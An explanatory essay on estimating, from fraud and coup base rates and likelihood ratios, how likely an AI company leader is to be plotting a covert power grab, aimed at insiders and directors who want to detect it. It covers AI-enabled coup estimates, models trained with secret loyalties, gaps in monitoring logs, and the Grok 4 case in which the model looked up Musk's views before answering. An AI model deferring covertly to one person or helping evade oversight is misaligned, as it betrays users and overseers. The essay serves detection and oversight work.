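Neither 1% nor 0.1% comes from data. The best-measured kind of secret wrongdoing by executives is corporate fraud, and even there researchers have to estimate the cases that nobody found. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) does this using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the five biggest American audit firms, after the scandal at its client Enron in late 2001. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to look hard for problems they might inherit. Journalists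 and short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls, were also looking for the next Enron.

The study compares 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large listed American companies. It counts only frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, so the extra scrutiny could not have deterred anyone from starting them. It assumes that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies and that the scrutiny exposed every fraud among them. On those assumptions, comparing how often frauds surfaced in the two groups gives the share that normally comes to light. The best estimate is one third, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%.

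In an average year between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that somebody later caught. If those were a third of all such frauds, about 10% of large companies were committing one, with an interval from 7% to 14%.

The assumption that Andersen's clients were as honest as other companies holds up fairly well. They looked no more fraudulent on eight different measures before the collapse, and frauds surfaced at similar rates in both groups from 2004 to 2006, after the attention had faded. But the assumption that scrutiny exposed every fraud is almost certainly false. A new auditor has little chance of finding a secret price-fixing agreement, for example. Any fraud that stayed hidden at a former Andersen client would push the true figure above 10%, so the study presents its estimate as a lower bound.

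However, it is a lower bound on *alleged* fraud. The cases behind it are shareholder lawsuits that companies settled for at least $3 million, and no court established that anyone had meant to deceive. The estimate also depends heavily on the definition of fraud. Counting only serious misreporting of the kind auditors can detect gives 2.5% of companies a year, while counting every accounting violation beyond clerical error gives 41%. Other studies that Dyck and colleagues review also use differing definitions, and their estimates range from 10% to 73%. An earlier draft by the same team, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2014), gave a different estimate of one company in seven, with only a quarter of frauds detected.

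The 10% is the share of companies with a fraud under way in a given year. The share that start one in a given year is lower, because frauds in the sample lasted about two years on average. An insider who has just seen a sign wants to know whether something is going on now, so the 10% is the right kind of figure. But it describes large listed companies around the turn of the century, and a private AI company, unlike them, has no short sellers studying its accounts.

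### Guesses about a takeover

No similar measurement exists for a covert power grab. There are only guesses, such as the AI Futures Project's 2% to 20% for a chief executive becoming dictator. These guesses can't be compared directly with the 10% for fraud, because they cover every company and the whole future, while the fraud figure is for one company in one year.

The guesses also assume that AI itself does not take over, so someone who gives an AI takeover an even chance would have to halve them to get the overall probability of a human dictator of this kind. But the guesses cover only successful plots by one person. The team says the probability would be higher if it included small groups, and an insider would also want to catch failed attempts.

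The guesses are much smaller when converted to a yearly risk per company. If the risk is spread evenly over 20 years and five leading companies (both numbers are invented), the guesses come to roughly 0.02% to 0.2% per company per year, well below any of the estimates for fraud.

The risk is unlikely to be spread evenly over time, though. In The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Tom Davidson says that the danger will probably appear and be settled within about four years, once AI can do most of the work of AI research. The host, Nathan Labenz, says in his introduction that Davidson does not think anyone at the leading companies is explicitly planning a coup now. On that view, the base rate is close to zero in most years and much higher in a few. An insider's starting estimate of the risk should therefore rise as the company hands its research over to AI,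 even if the chief executive has done nothing new.

Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States over 30 years at about 10%, counting coups by a president as well as by a company. He would put the risk at around 2% from existing political trends alone, so most of his estimate depends on what he expects AI to do, which can't be checked against any past record. On the AXRP podcast he called the number "very made up". He had imagined a couple of uncertain steps at about 40% each, which would multiply to 16%, and then wondered whether he should go higher because a company and a head of state are separate routes to a coup.

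### What to compare a chief executive with

Every base rate is the rate for some group, and a chief executive who might be plotting belongs to several groups at once. Statisticians call the difficulty of choosing among them the reference class problem.

Coups are the obvious alternative to fraud for estimating how rare the wrongdoing is. *Coups and regimes* counts 491 attempts since 1950 in more than 12,000 country-years (one country for one year), or about 4% per country per year, and roughly half succeeded. The rate varies enormously between countries, and Bolivia alone had 23 of the attempts. Powell and Thyne, political scientists who keep one of the standard datasets, define coups as "illegal and overt" attempts by soldiers or others inside the state to unseat its leader. A company's plot would fit this definition badly because it would be covert and start outside the state.

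Executives usually don't have troops either. Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2026) found in *Coup leaders* that soldiers led most coups between 1950 and 2020, and civilians only a small number. Someone worried about AI would reply that loyal AI systems could do what soldiers used to do. That may be right, but it is a reason to set the old rates aside, not a way to estimate the new one.

Self-coups are a closer match. These are rapid, illegal power grabs by national leaders already in office, who weaken the institutions meant to check them, much as a chief executive might weaken a board. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith, 2024) verified 147 self-coups that took place between 1950 and 2022. Over the same 12,000 country-years, that is a little over 1% per country per year.

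Coup records, like fraud records, leave out cases that nobody discovered. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies, but it omits plotters who lost their nerve and told no one. No event like the Andersen collapse has let anyone estimate how many there were.

The closest comparison would be founders who entrench themselves, keeping control of a company by rewriting its voting rules or filling its board with friends. But it is hard to decide which cases to count. Davidson thinks it quite likely that AI company leaders will use their systems to add to their own influence at the margin, and much less likely that one will do something egregious, such as planting a secret loyalty in them. A broad definition would therefore give a high base rate for something that is often legal, and a narrow one would leave almost no cases.

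Some insiders share the worry. Court documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, include an email in which Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, objected to a structure that would let the email's recipient become a dictator if he chose to. The AI Futures Project quotes it as evidence that fear of an "AGI dictatorship" (AGI being AI that matches people at most tasks) was part of the reason for OpenAI's nonprofit structure. The email shows that founders took the possibility seriously, but not that any of them was planning it, so it can't be used to estimate how common such plans are.

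The table applies the invented likelihood ratio of 6 to each starting figure.

| Comparison | Before the sign | After the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged securities fraud, per large company per year | 10% | 40% |
| Coup attempts, per country per year | 4% | 20% |
| Self-coups, per country per year | about 1.2% | about 7% |
| Highest AI Futures Project guess, spread over 20 years and five companies | about 0.2% | about 1.2% |
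| Lowest AI Futures Project guess, spread the same way | about 0.02% | about 0.1% |

An insider who sees the same log entry could put the chance of wrongdoing anywhere from one in a thousand to two in five, depending on how rare that wrongdoing is. Using a ratio of 6 in every case is a simplification, because a sign that is common among plotters might be no more common among fraudsters than among anyone else.

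Much of the dispute over the starting probability goes away once the insider says exactly what they suspect. A director who wonders whether the chief executive is misleading investors can reasonably start from about 10%. That figure is far too high for a covert power grab, since most fraudsters want money or a better share price and have no plan to seize power. For a typical year, 1% already looks generous and 0.1% is easy to defend, though nobody can show that either is right. It is sensible to work through both to see whether the decision changes, and to ask anyone who starts much higher what they know about this company that justifies it.

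### Grok and Elon Musk's opinions

In July 2025 the public saw an anomaly of this kind. Musk's company xAI released its model Grok 4 on 9 July, and within two days users had noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. The position paper on secret loyalties describes this case without naming the model. In one answer about Israel and the Palestinians, 54 of the 64 citations concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced the behaviour at the first attempt. When he asked the model which side it supported and told it to answer in one word, it searched for Musk's posts on X, his social network, and answered "Israel". AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) reports similar behaviour on the question of whether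 to colonise Mars.

The suspicious reading is that someone at xAI made Grok 4 defer to the company's owner. The model's written reasoning seems to support this, since it includes the line "alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered", quoted in Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* (2025). That August, Davidson alleged more broadly on AXRP that Musk was altering Grok's prompts to make it promote political views he liked.

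xAI had given an innocent explanation of the searches on 15 July. It said that when someone asked Grok what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, knew that xAI had built it, and went looking for what xAI or Musk had said so as to align itself with the company. xAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation) to tell Grok to form its own view, and published the change. It also said that this was not how a truth-seeking AI should behave and that it was working on a fix to the model itself, The Decoder (2025) reports. This statement dealt with the searches and not with Davidson's wider allegation.

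The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions* reports that Grok's behaviour surprised some experts. Their surprise suggests a low false-alarm rate, meaning that models with no hidden loyalty rarely do this. But the likelihood ratio also depends on the hit rate, and a model with a competently hidden loyalty would be unlikely to look up its master's opinions where any user could watch. The behaviour may therefore be very weak evidence of a *secret* loyalty. It is better evidence of something cruder, such as a careless attempt to please the owner.

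Willison found further evidence for the innocent reading. Grok printed its system prompt, which did not mention Musk and told the model to look for sources representing all sides. That makes a written instruction about Musk unlikely, though it leaves open what happened in training. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom Grok supported, Grok gave a long comparison of the arguments on each side. When another user asked the original question, Grok searched for its own past statements and answered "Palestine". All of this fits a model looking for its own opinion. A general loyalty to Musk would probably have shown up under both wordings, although one trained to respond only to particular questions might not. Willison thought there was a good chance that the behaviour was unintended.

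xAI's change to the prompt does little to settle the matter, because an instruction to ignore Musk's views would probably reduce the searches whichever explanation was true. A better test would be to tell the same model that a different company had built it. If it then looked up that company's owner, xAI's explanation would gain a lot of support, and if it still went to Musk, the cause would more likely lie in its training. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recommends testing of this general kind, in which researchers compare how a model treats one person with how it treats similar people. They could also check whether Grok's answers lean towards Musk's business interests when it has not searched for anything.

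None of these tests would reveal intent, which the same agenda makes part of its definition of a secret loyalty. The agenda uses Grok as an illustration "whether deliberate or not". Evidence of intent would have to come from inside the company, from the training data, the instructions to the people who rated the model's answers, or any message asking for a change. Outsiders had less to go on than usual because xAI released Grok 4 without the safety report that developers often publish with a new model (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). On the public evidence, xAI's account of the searches is the more likely one, and an employee with access to the training records could have checked it in an afternoon.

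## What fraud research found when it tested warning signs

Since the 1980s, researchers have measured hit rates and false-alarm rates for warning signs that managers are falsifying accounts, but nobody has done this for wrongdoing by the leaders of AI companies. Some signs that auditors relied on every day proved nearly useless.

### Signs without a comparison group

Early researchers asked auditors which warning signs they believed predicted fraud. In 1986 Steve Albrecht and Marshall Romney gave a long list of red flags to audit partners, the senior people who sign off a company's accounts. *The Differences In Perceived Level Of Fraud-Detecting Effectiveness* (Moyes, 2007) reports that the partners thought only about a third of the signs were significant predictors of fraud, and that those tended to concern managers' personal character. A decade later, auditors at another large firm ranked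 thirty signs and again put managers' attitudes first, with dishonesty towards the auditor at the top. When Moyes asked external and internal auditors to rate the 42 red flags in the American auditing standard on fraud, the two groups differed significantly on 17.

These surveys are opinion polls, and most of the people polled had little evidence on which to base their opinions. Bourke and Van Peursem (2004), in *Detecting Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, cite research from 1997 showing that most auditors had never knowingly encountered management fraud. Such an auditor can't know how often fraudsters show a given warning sign, and has probably never counted how often honest clients show it.

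The standard's own list has a different weakness. It groups red flags into pressure, opportunity and rationalisation (squaring the act with one's conscience), which auditors call the fraud triangle. Skousen (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Relevance and Predictive Ability*, traces it to Donald Cressey, who around 1950 interviewed about 200 people imprisoned for embezzlement. Cressey knew far more about real offenders than the auditors did, but he interviewed only convicts, so he couldn't tell how many other people had the same money troubles and access and stole nothing.

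In 1989 James Loebbecke, Martha Eining and John Willingham turned a similar idea into a model for auditors. They argued that management fraud requires three things together: conditions that allow it, a motive, and an attitude that lets the manager justify it. If one is missing, fraud is unlikely however strong the other two are, which makes the model stricter than a plain list of signs. They tested it by asking audit partners about frauds they had dealt with, and most of those cases had shown at least one sign from each group. Hayes (2006) reports in *An Examination of the Factors That Influence an Auditor's Decision* that the three researchers also thought fraud too rare for auditors to learn about it from experience.

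Their survey covered only frauds, so it gives something like a hit rate for the three-part pattern but not a false-alarm rate. Plenty of honest companies must also have weak controls, a profit target to hit and an arrogant chief executive.

The best-known current figures have the same gap. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, surveys its members every two years. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases. Each examiner described the largest fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and marked which of 20 behavioural red flags the culprit had shown. Culprits showed at least one in 84% of cases. The most common was living beyond one's means, at 39%, followed by financial difficulties at 29%. About 12% of culprits had been unwilling to share their duties, and 11% had bullied or intimidated people.

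The 84% is only a hit rate, because the examiners never filled in the form for an honest employee. The list includes divorce, irritability, complaints about pay and a close friendship with a customer, so a lot of honest people would get at least one mark. The survey doesn't show how many. If, for illustration, 60% would, the likelihood ratio would be 84 divided by 60, or 1.4, and a 1% suspicion would rise to about 1.4%. If only 20% would, the ratio would be 4.2, which would be useful.

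The examiners also knew the outcome of each case. An examiner who has just proved that a manager was stealing will probably remember the manager as defensive, but might have remembered the same conversations as ordinary bad temper if the accounts had turned out to be in order.

About 16% of these culprits were owners or executives, and only 6% of cases involved false financial statements. The rest were mainly thefts and kickbacks, and the survey covers only people who defrauded their own employer. ACFE's breakdown by type of fraud shows that the warning signs vary with what the person was doing. Excessive pressure from inside the organisation appeared in 16% of the cases with false financial statements, compared with 5% of all cases. So even a well-tested sign of theft might be useless for spotting other kinds of wrongdoing.

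### What differed when researchers added honest companies

In the 1990s, researchers began to use a better design. They took companies that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, had accused of false accounting, paired each with a similar company it had not accused, and looked for differences.

Much of this work concerned boards. Skousen summarises a 1996 study by Mark Beasley that found that having an audit committee (the directors who oversee the accounts) made no significant difference to the likelihood of fraud. Fraud was less likely where outside directors owned more of the company's shares and had served longer. The audit committee's membership and habits were more informative than its existence. In 2002 Abbott and colleagues found less fraud where the committee was independent of management and met at least four times a year.

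Based on a comparison of companies, Skousen advised extra caution about those whose audit committees had few outside directors or whose managers owned more than 5% of the shares. *Fraudulent Financial Reporting* found that, compared with the industry norm, fraud companies in the technology industry had boards that were less independent, fewer audit committee meetings and less support from internal auditors.

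Because half the companies in a paired comparison are chosen for having committed fraud, the results show which signs differ between the two groups but not how likely a company with a given sign is to be guilty. The "honest" half will also contain some frauds that nobody caught, which would make real signs look weaker than they are. This matters if Dyck and colleagues are right that about two thirds of frauds stay hidden. Signs can also look stronger than they are. If regulators tend to investigate companies with weak boards, a weak board will look like a sign of fraud when it is partly a sign of being investigated.

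### Checklists and the dilution effect

In a 1989 experiment, Karen Pincus had some auditors assess a case with a red-flag questionnaire and others without one. The questionnaire made auditors more thorough and more consistent in the facts they gathered. It made no significant difference to their ratings of fraud risk on a case without fraud, but on a case with a real fraud, the auditors who used it rated the risk lower than those who did not.

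In signal detection terms, that is about the worst result a tool can produce. A tool that makes people more suspicious of everyone at least produces more hits along with more false alarms, but the questionnaire lowered suspicion only where there was fraud. Pincus guessed that unaided auditors had dwelt on the bad signs, while the questionnaire led its users to weigh good, bad and neutral facts evenly.

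In 1997, Mark Zimbelman found that auditors who had to assess fraud risk as a separate step spent more time reading the red flags and planned more hours of work. They added hours to the honest case as well as the fraudulent one, so the step made them more worried without making them better at telling the two apart.

Wood's *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect* offers an explanation for Pincus's result: irrelevant details tend to weaken the effect of good evidence on people's judgments. By Bayes' rule, a fact that is equally common among the guilty and the innocent has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change an estimate of guilt. But in 1992 Karl Hackenbrack showed that auditors lowered their estimates of fraud risk when such facts appeared alongside real red flags. The likely reason is that people judge by resemblance. They compare a company with their picture of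 a typical fraudulent one, and every detail that doesn't fit seems to count against fraud, even if it is irrelevant.

Wood suspected that a checklist would make this worse, because a list of red flags describes a typical fraud. The experiment used 140 senior auditors from four of the largest accounting firms, who averaged just over three years' experience. Each read about a fictional publisher of college textbooks and rated the likelihood of fraud from 0 to 9. Some received only relevant facts. Others also read that the publisher had dropped one of its 11 holidays, that its property tax had fallen and that last year's audit had come in slightly under budget. Half the auditors had a checklist.

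The irrelevant facts lowered the average rating by 0.63 points among auditors who used a checklist. Among auditors without one, the rating rose by 0.15, which is no real change. This evidence is only suggestive, because the difference between the groups was barely significant even on a lenient one-sided test, and the lack of dilution among auditors without a checklist contradicts Hackenbrack's finding.

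In the riskier version of the publisher, the chief executive's family held four of the seven board seats. When people saw only relevant facts, checklist users rated the risk at 7.00 and the others rated it at 6.07. When irrelevant facts were added, checklist users rated it at 6.50 and the others at 6.60. On these figures, the checklist improved people's judgement only when someone had already removed the irrelevant material, which nobody does outside an experiment.

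Wood suggests that a less experienced auditor could fill in the checklist and a manager could make the judgement, because a 1999 experiment by Sandra Shelton found no dilution among partners and experienced managers. Another option is to compute the rating from the answers by a fixed rule.

Auditors' fraud risk ratings also depend on which factors are on the list. In *The effect of alternative fraud model use on auditors' fraud risk judgments*, 89 auditors assessed a case using either the fraud triangle or a "fraud diamond", which adds the person's capability to commit the fraud. The diamond group rated the risk significantly higher. Higher ratings are an improvement only if they rise more for guilty companies than for innocent ones, even if they are more conservative, as the diamond's supporters say.

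Auditors may assess fraud risk better with a story than with a checklist. Bierstaker, Hanes-Downey, Rose and Thibodeau (2018) gave some auditors a one-page account of a real fraud from the SEC's files and others a traditional checklist. *Fraud Risk Assessment*, which summarises their two experiments, reports in its subtitle that the story-based approach outperformed the checklist. The researchers thought that stories helped novices organise their knowledge as experts do. This gives some support to working from detailed scenarios such as the OpenBrain one, though a vivid story is safer to learn from when the fraud really happened.

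### Letting a formula do the weighing

A weighted model uses past cases to estimate how much each warning sign matters, a judgment that a checklist leaves to the user. In *A decision aid for assessing the likelihood of fraudulent financial reporting* (2000), Timothy Bell and Joseph Carcello fitted a logistic regression to 77 audits of companies that had committed fraud and 305 of companies that had not. Logistic regression gives each factor a weight according to how well it separates the two groups, adds up the weights of the factors present and turns the total into a probability.

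Bourke and Van Peursem list the few factors that were included: rapid growth, a weak control environment, managers preoccupied with meeting profit forecasts, managers who lied to the auditors or were overly evasive, and the type of ownership. A last term covered weak controls combined with an aggressive attitude to financial reporting, since the combination added information that the two factors did not provide separately.

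Bell and Carcello then compared the model with practising auditors. The model was significantly more accurate on the 77 frauds, and there was no significant difference on the honest companies. It caught more fraud without significantly more false alarms, which is what a warning tool should do and the reverse of what Pincus had found for the questionnaire. The formula also avoids dilution, because facts outside it don't affect the total.

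One company in five in the sample was fraudulent, far more than any auditor meets in practice, so the probabilities would be much too high for ordinary clients unless someone corrected for the base rate. Some of the inputs are also judgements, such as whether a manager was "overly evasive". Most of the difficulty is in making those judgements, which is much easier after the fraud has been exposed.

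Auditors have been slow to use such models. Bourke and Van Peursem say that prediction models tend to produce a high proportion of false positives, so auditors disregard them and don't change their planned tests. Hayes reviews experiments in which people rejected a formula's answer because they trusted their own judgement more. In 1997 Eining, Jones and Loebbecke tested a computer system that took auditors through the reasoning step by step. Its users distinguished more sharply between levels of fraud risk than people who received only a model's score, and were more consistent in what they did next.

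### Two scores that anyone can calculate

Bell and Carcello's model requires an auditor's inside knowledge, but other researchers looked for warning signs in the figures that companies publish. The best-known result is the M-score, which Messod Beneish published in *The Detection of Earnings Manipulation* (1999) after comparing 74 companies that had manipulated their profits with 2,332 that were not known to have done so.

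The M-score combines eight ratios, most of which compare this year's accounts with last year's. If customers' unpaid bills have grown much faster than sales, for example, the company may be recording sales that never happened. Another ratio measures how much of the profit has not yet arrived as cash. A company is a suspected manipulator if the weighted total of its ratios exceeds a cutoff. The right cutoff depends on how much worse it is to miss a manipulator than to accuse an honest company. With a cutoff suited to an investor who considers a miss far worse, the score caught 76% of the manipulators and wrongly flagged 17.5% of the other companies. Beneish had used these same companies to build the model, which makes it look more accurate than it is. In summarizing the results, Beneish claimed only that the model identified about half of manipulators before the public found out.

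On the more favorable figures, the score flags 76% of companies that misreport and 17.5% of those that don't, a likelihood ratio of about 4.3. Dyck and colleagues estimate that 2.5% of large companies a year commit serious misreporting of the kind auditors can detect. At that rate, 25 of every 1,000 companies are misreporting, and the score flags 19 of them along with about 171 of the 975 honest ones. Of the 190 flagged companies, 10% are guilty. If 10% of all companies were misreporting, about a third of the flagged companies would be guilty.

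Calling all 1,000 companies honest would be correct for 975 of them, while the M-score classifies about 823 correctly. Overall accuracy is therefore a nearly useless measure when wrongdoing is rare, and a buyer who is quoted it should ask the seller for the tool's hit rate and false-alarm rate separately.

The F-score comes from *Predicting Material Accounting Misstatements* (2011) by Patricia Dechow, Weili Ge, Chad Larson and Richard Sloan, who examined more than 2,000 SEC enforcement releases. Its basic version uses seven items, including growth in unpaid customer bills and unsold inventory, and whether the company has recently issued shares or debt. The model estimates the probability that a company's accounts are misstated and divides it by the average probability for all companies, so a score of 1 is average risk and a score of 2 is twice that. Because misstatement is rare, the score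 is close to a likelihood ratio. With a cutoff of 1, it flagged roughly two thirds of the misstating companies and a little over a third of the rest, a likelihood ratio of about 2.

Individual financial ratios are even worse at detecting fraud. *Can financial ratios detect fraudulent financial reporting?* compared 79 fraudulent companies with honest ones of similar size in the same industry and period. Classifying companies by their ratios missed between 58% and 98% of the frauds, depending on the year.

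In *Detecting Accounting Fraud in Publicly Traded U.S. Firms Using a Machine Learning Approach* (2020), Yang Bao, Bin Ke and three colleagues trained a large set of decision trees on 28 raw figures from company accounts, without first turning them into ratios. Given one fraudulent and one honest company picked at random from 2003 to 2008, their model ranked the fraudulent one as more suspicious about 72.5% of the time, compared with about 67% for a model built on the ratios behind the F-score. Even among the 1% of companies the new model ranked most suspicious, more than nine in ten had no known fraud.

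Stephen Walker re-examined the data and code in Econ Journal Watch in 2021. Accounting frauds often last for years, and the team had meant to avoid training the model on the early years of a fraud and then crediting it for recognising the same company later. Walker found that their coding had split some long frauds into separate cases, which let this happen, and that the model's advantage shrank when the coding was fixed. The team replied in the same journal and later published a correction. A person can easily make the same mistake by drawing up a list of warning signs with a particular executive in mind and then finding that the executive fits it.

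### Figures the manager cannot rewrite

In a 2024 study, Joseph Brazel, Keith Jones and Qiyang Lian asked 30 auditors which benchmarks they used to judge whether a company's figures looked odd. They then tested those benchmarks on 429 frauds that the SEC had documented between 1994 and 2014, and on companies without fraud. The two most common benchmarks relied only on the company's own financial statements, for example by comparing this year's revenue with last year's. NC State's *Study IDs Best 'Red Flags' Auditors Can Use to Spot Financial Fraud* quotes Brazel as saying that neither was a good indicator and that "sometimes they didn't work at all".

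Industry data, cash flows and non-financial measures were all better warning signs. The best single sign was a company's revenue growing much faster than the rest of its industry's. Brazel and his colleagues also found that some companies cheated when revenue fell across the whole industry, because they didn't want to admit that theirs had fallen too. This corrected a common belief that companies cheat to keep up with successful competitors.

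This is probably because a manager who falsified last year's accounts has also falsified the benchmark for this year's, but cannot falsify the accounts of every competitor. A company's number of shops or employees is also harder to fake than its revenue, because people outside the finance department can count them.

Auditors often fail to compare reported sales with non-financial figures. In an earlier experiment, described in Journal of Accountancy's *Highlights of fraud research* (2015), Brazel, Jones and Douglas Prawitt gave 110 audit seniors a case that included non-financial figures. Fewer than a third used them to estimate what sales should be. Where those figures clashed with the reported sales, one auditor out of 21 noted a material difference. In a second experiment, the researchers prompted the auditors to make the comparison, and those who had also been told that the client was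 high-risk were more likely to react.

### What executives say and how they live

Researchers have also studied chief executives directly, which comes closer to what a director or colleague sees. David Larcker and Anastasia Zakolyukina, in *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls* (2012), analysed transcripts of nearly 30,000 calls between executives and investors. They labelled a call deceptive if the company later had to correct its accounts substantially. Executives on those calls referred more often to general knowledge ("as everyone knows") and less often to shareholder value, and chief executives used more extremely positive words. A model based on word choice did only 6% to 16% better than chance, and many honest chief executives also use extremely positive words.

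People do worse at the same task than one might hope. In *Improving Experienced Auditors' Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives* (2016), experienced auditors judged what chief executives had said on such calls. They were less accurate about fraudulent companies than honest ones, unless they had been told beforehand to treat negative emotion as a cue. The Journal of Accountancy gives success rates of about 50% for untrained people and 75% for trained and experienced ones. If 75% applied equally to liars and truth-tellers, the likelihood ratio would be 3. Visible anxiety is little help except under extreme stress. Some studies have found that auditors judge less accurately when they know the client well, and the same may be true of long-serving directors.

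Robert Davidson, Aiyesha Dey and Abbie Smith (2015) compared the private conduct of executives at fraudulent companies with that of executives elsewhere. Chief executives and finance chiefs with a legal record, which could include traffic violations, were more likely to commit fraud. Owning luxury cars, boats and houses was not linked to an executive's own fraud, but other people at companies with a free-spending chief executive were more likely to commit fraud or make serious errors.

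Living beyond one's means is the most common red flag in the ACFE's survey, but a similar sign failed to identify guilty executives here once researchers compared them with an honest group. The signs differ because a rich executive can afford a boat. Living beyond one's means may still be a decent sign for a payroll clerk, but anyone who relied on the survey's 39% figure to apply it to chief executives would have been wrong.

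### What an AI company can borrow

Bell and Carcello had 77 known frauds to learn from, and Brazel and his colleagues had 429. There are no known cases of a covert power grab at an AI company, so nobody can fit weights to its warning signs. A formula with guessed weights would be a checklist that looks more precise than it is.

AI companies could still estimate the false-alarm rate, which is half of the likelihood ratio, because it comes from innocent cases and they have presumably had plenty of those. A company could count how many of its senior executives over the past three years had an exemption from logging, took a project out of the usual review or moved testers to a different manager. If 80% of ordinary executives have had a logging exemption, that sign's likelihood ratio can't exceed 1.25, and it can come off the list. If 2% have, the sign might be very informative and should stay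 on the list until someone learns more. No company seems to have published such a count. Pooling figures from several companies would make it harder for one company's bad habits to pass as normal.

Several of the auditors' red flags, such as pressure to meet targets and dependence on a few founders, describe the whole AI industry, so they are as useless as rapid growth for judging a single developer. The 2024 research addresses this problem by looking for what one company does that its competitors don't. For instance, it would be odd if only one developer stopped outside testers from choosing their own tests.

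Brazel's finding about prior-year figures also bears on the advice to keep a dated record of who can alter a model or switch off monitoring. That record is a good baseline only if the leader could not have shaped it. Figures from outside the company would be better. A cloud provider or chip supplier, for example, knows roughly how much computing power the company used, and a director could compare that with the total that executives say they allocated to projects. A large unexplained remainder would be like sales rising while the number of shops falls. Nobody has tested this as a warning sign, and every company would probably show some remainder, because even honest records of computing power are messy.

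The experiments on auditors apply more easily to AI labs than the lists of red flags do, because they concern how people weigh evidence rather than what fraud looks like. An insider's file on a chief executive will fill up with remarks about manner, working hours, charitable gifts and old quarrels. If Wood is right, these harmless details will make a serious warning sign seem less important to a reader, and a list of red flags could make this worse. To guard against this, one person could collect the material and remove anything that would be just as likely if the chief executive were honest, and another could judge what remains without seeing what was removed.

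The fraud research applies much more directly to ordinary wrongdoing. A director who suspects the chief executive of overstating revenue to investors can compare the company's growth with its competitors' and with its own cash receipts, look at who sits on the audit committee, and get a likelihood ratio based on actual cases.

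## When several signs together show more than one

An insider who has found one weak sign will usually look for others, which is sensible because one piece of evidence rarely settles a question. Zlotnick observed in *Theorem for Prediction*, a CIA article about probability, that as evidence builds up it usually just makes one explanation more likely and another less likely. But three signs can be strong evidence or no better than one, depending on why honest leaders show them.

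### Multiplying likelihood ratios

In the earlier example, 60% of plotters and 10% of honest chief executives had unmonitored access to a new model, a likelihood ratio of 6. Suppose the insider finds two more signs, each with the same invented figures: a gap in the monitoring records during a training run, and a cut in outside testers' time with the model.

If the signs are independent, their ratios multiply. Independent here means that one sign makes the others no more likely among honest companies, and also no more likely among companies with a plot. Three signs with a ratio of 6 each then have a joint ratio of 6 × 6 × 6, or 216. This raises the odds of a plot from 1:99 to 216:99, and the probability from 1% to about 69%.

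In a group of 100,000 chief executives that includes 1,000 plotters, 216 of the plotters (60% of 60% of 60%) show all three signs. Only 99 of the 99,000 honest executives do (10% of 10% of 10%), so 216 of the 315 people under suspicion are guilty. Requiring each extra sign rules out nine in ten of the remaining innocent people but only four in ten of the remaining plotters.

The starting probability still matters. Someone who starts at 0.1% ends up at about 18%.

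A sign that somebody looked for and didn't find also belongs in the calculation, with a ratio of about 0.44 (40% divided by 90%). If an insider finds two signs, and also finds that the testers' time has not changed, the combined ratio is 6 × 6 × 0.44, or about 16, which raises 1% to about 14%. Leaving out the third check would give about 27%. That check is easy to leave out because people seldom write memos about things that turned out to be normal.

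### One innocent cause behind all three signs

Odd events at an honest company often share a cause. A single break-in by hackers, for example, might lead executives to handle the response on a system outside the usual logs, engineers to take the monitoring offline to check whether the intruders had tampered with it, and the security team to shut out all outsiders, including the testers.

Suppose an honest company is dealing with a breach 5% of the time, and each sign appears in 90% of breaches. Each sign's overall false-alarm rate is still 10%, so on its own it looks as useful as before. Calculating the chance that an honest company shows all three signs then takes four steps.

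1. Breaches account for 5% × 90%, or 4.5 percentage points, of each sign's 10% false-alarm rate.
2. The other 5.5 points come from the 95% of the time when there is no breach. Each sign therefore appears in 5.5 ÷ 95, or about 5.8%, of those periods.
3. All three signs appear together in 90% × 90% × 90%, or 72.9%, of breaches, but in only about 0.02% of other periods (5.8% multiplied by itself twice).
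4. Breaches contribute 5% × 72.9%, or 3.65%, and the other periods add about 0.02%. The total is about 3.7%.

With independent signs the figure was 0.1%, so the possibility of a breach makes this false alarm about 37 times as common. The share of plotters who show all three signs is still 21.6%, so the joint likelihood ratio is about 5.9. Together, the three signs raise a 1% suspicion to about 5.6%, slightly less than a single sign would. An insider who multiplied the three ratios would get 69%.

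Studying the signs one at a time would not reveal this. Asking whether there was a breach would help a great deal, and that is much easier to answer than whether there is a plot. If there was no breach, the three signs have a joint ratio of about 1,100, which raises a 1% suspicion to about 92%. If there was a breach, most honest companies would show the same signs, so the joint ratio can be no higher than about 1.4 and the signs are nearly worthless.

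In a real case, a merger, a rushed launch or a press leak could also produce several signs at once, and the insider might not think of the right explanation. The 92% also depends on the signs being independent when there is no breach.

Signs can also cluster among plotters, which makes a combination stronger evidence. If the three steps are parts of one plan, so that every plotter who takes one of them takes all three, then 60% of plotters show all three signs instead of 21.6%. The joint ratio in the breach example would then be about 16. The insider needs to know whether the signs cluster more in guilty companies than in innocent ones. A company that counted how many of its past executives had logging exemptions could also count how often an exemption coincided with a gap in monitoring, which would help show how much the signs cluster when there is no plot.

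### Long lists

Suppose a company watches 30 independent indicators, and each has a 10% chance of appearing for innocent reasons in any quarter. The chance that none appears is about 4%, that exactly one appears about 14%, and that exactly two appear about 23%, which leaves a 59% chance of three or more. Over a year, an innocent company has only about a 3% chance of never having a quarter with three or more.

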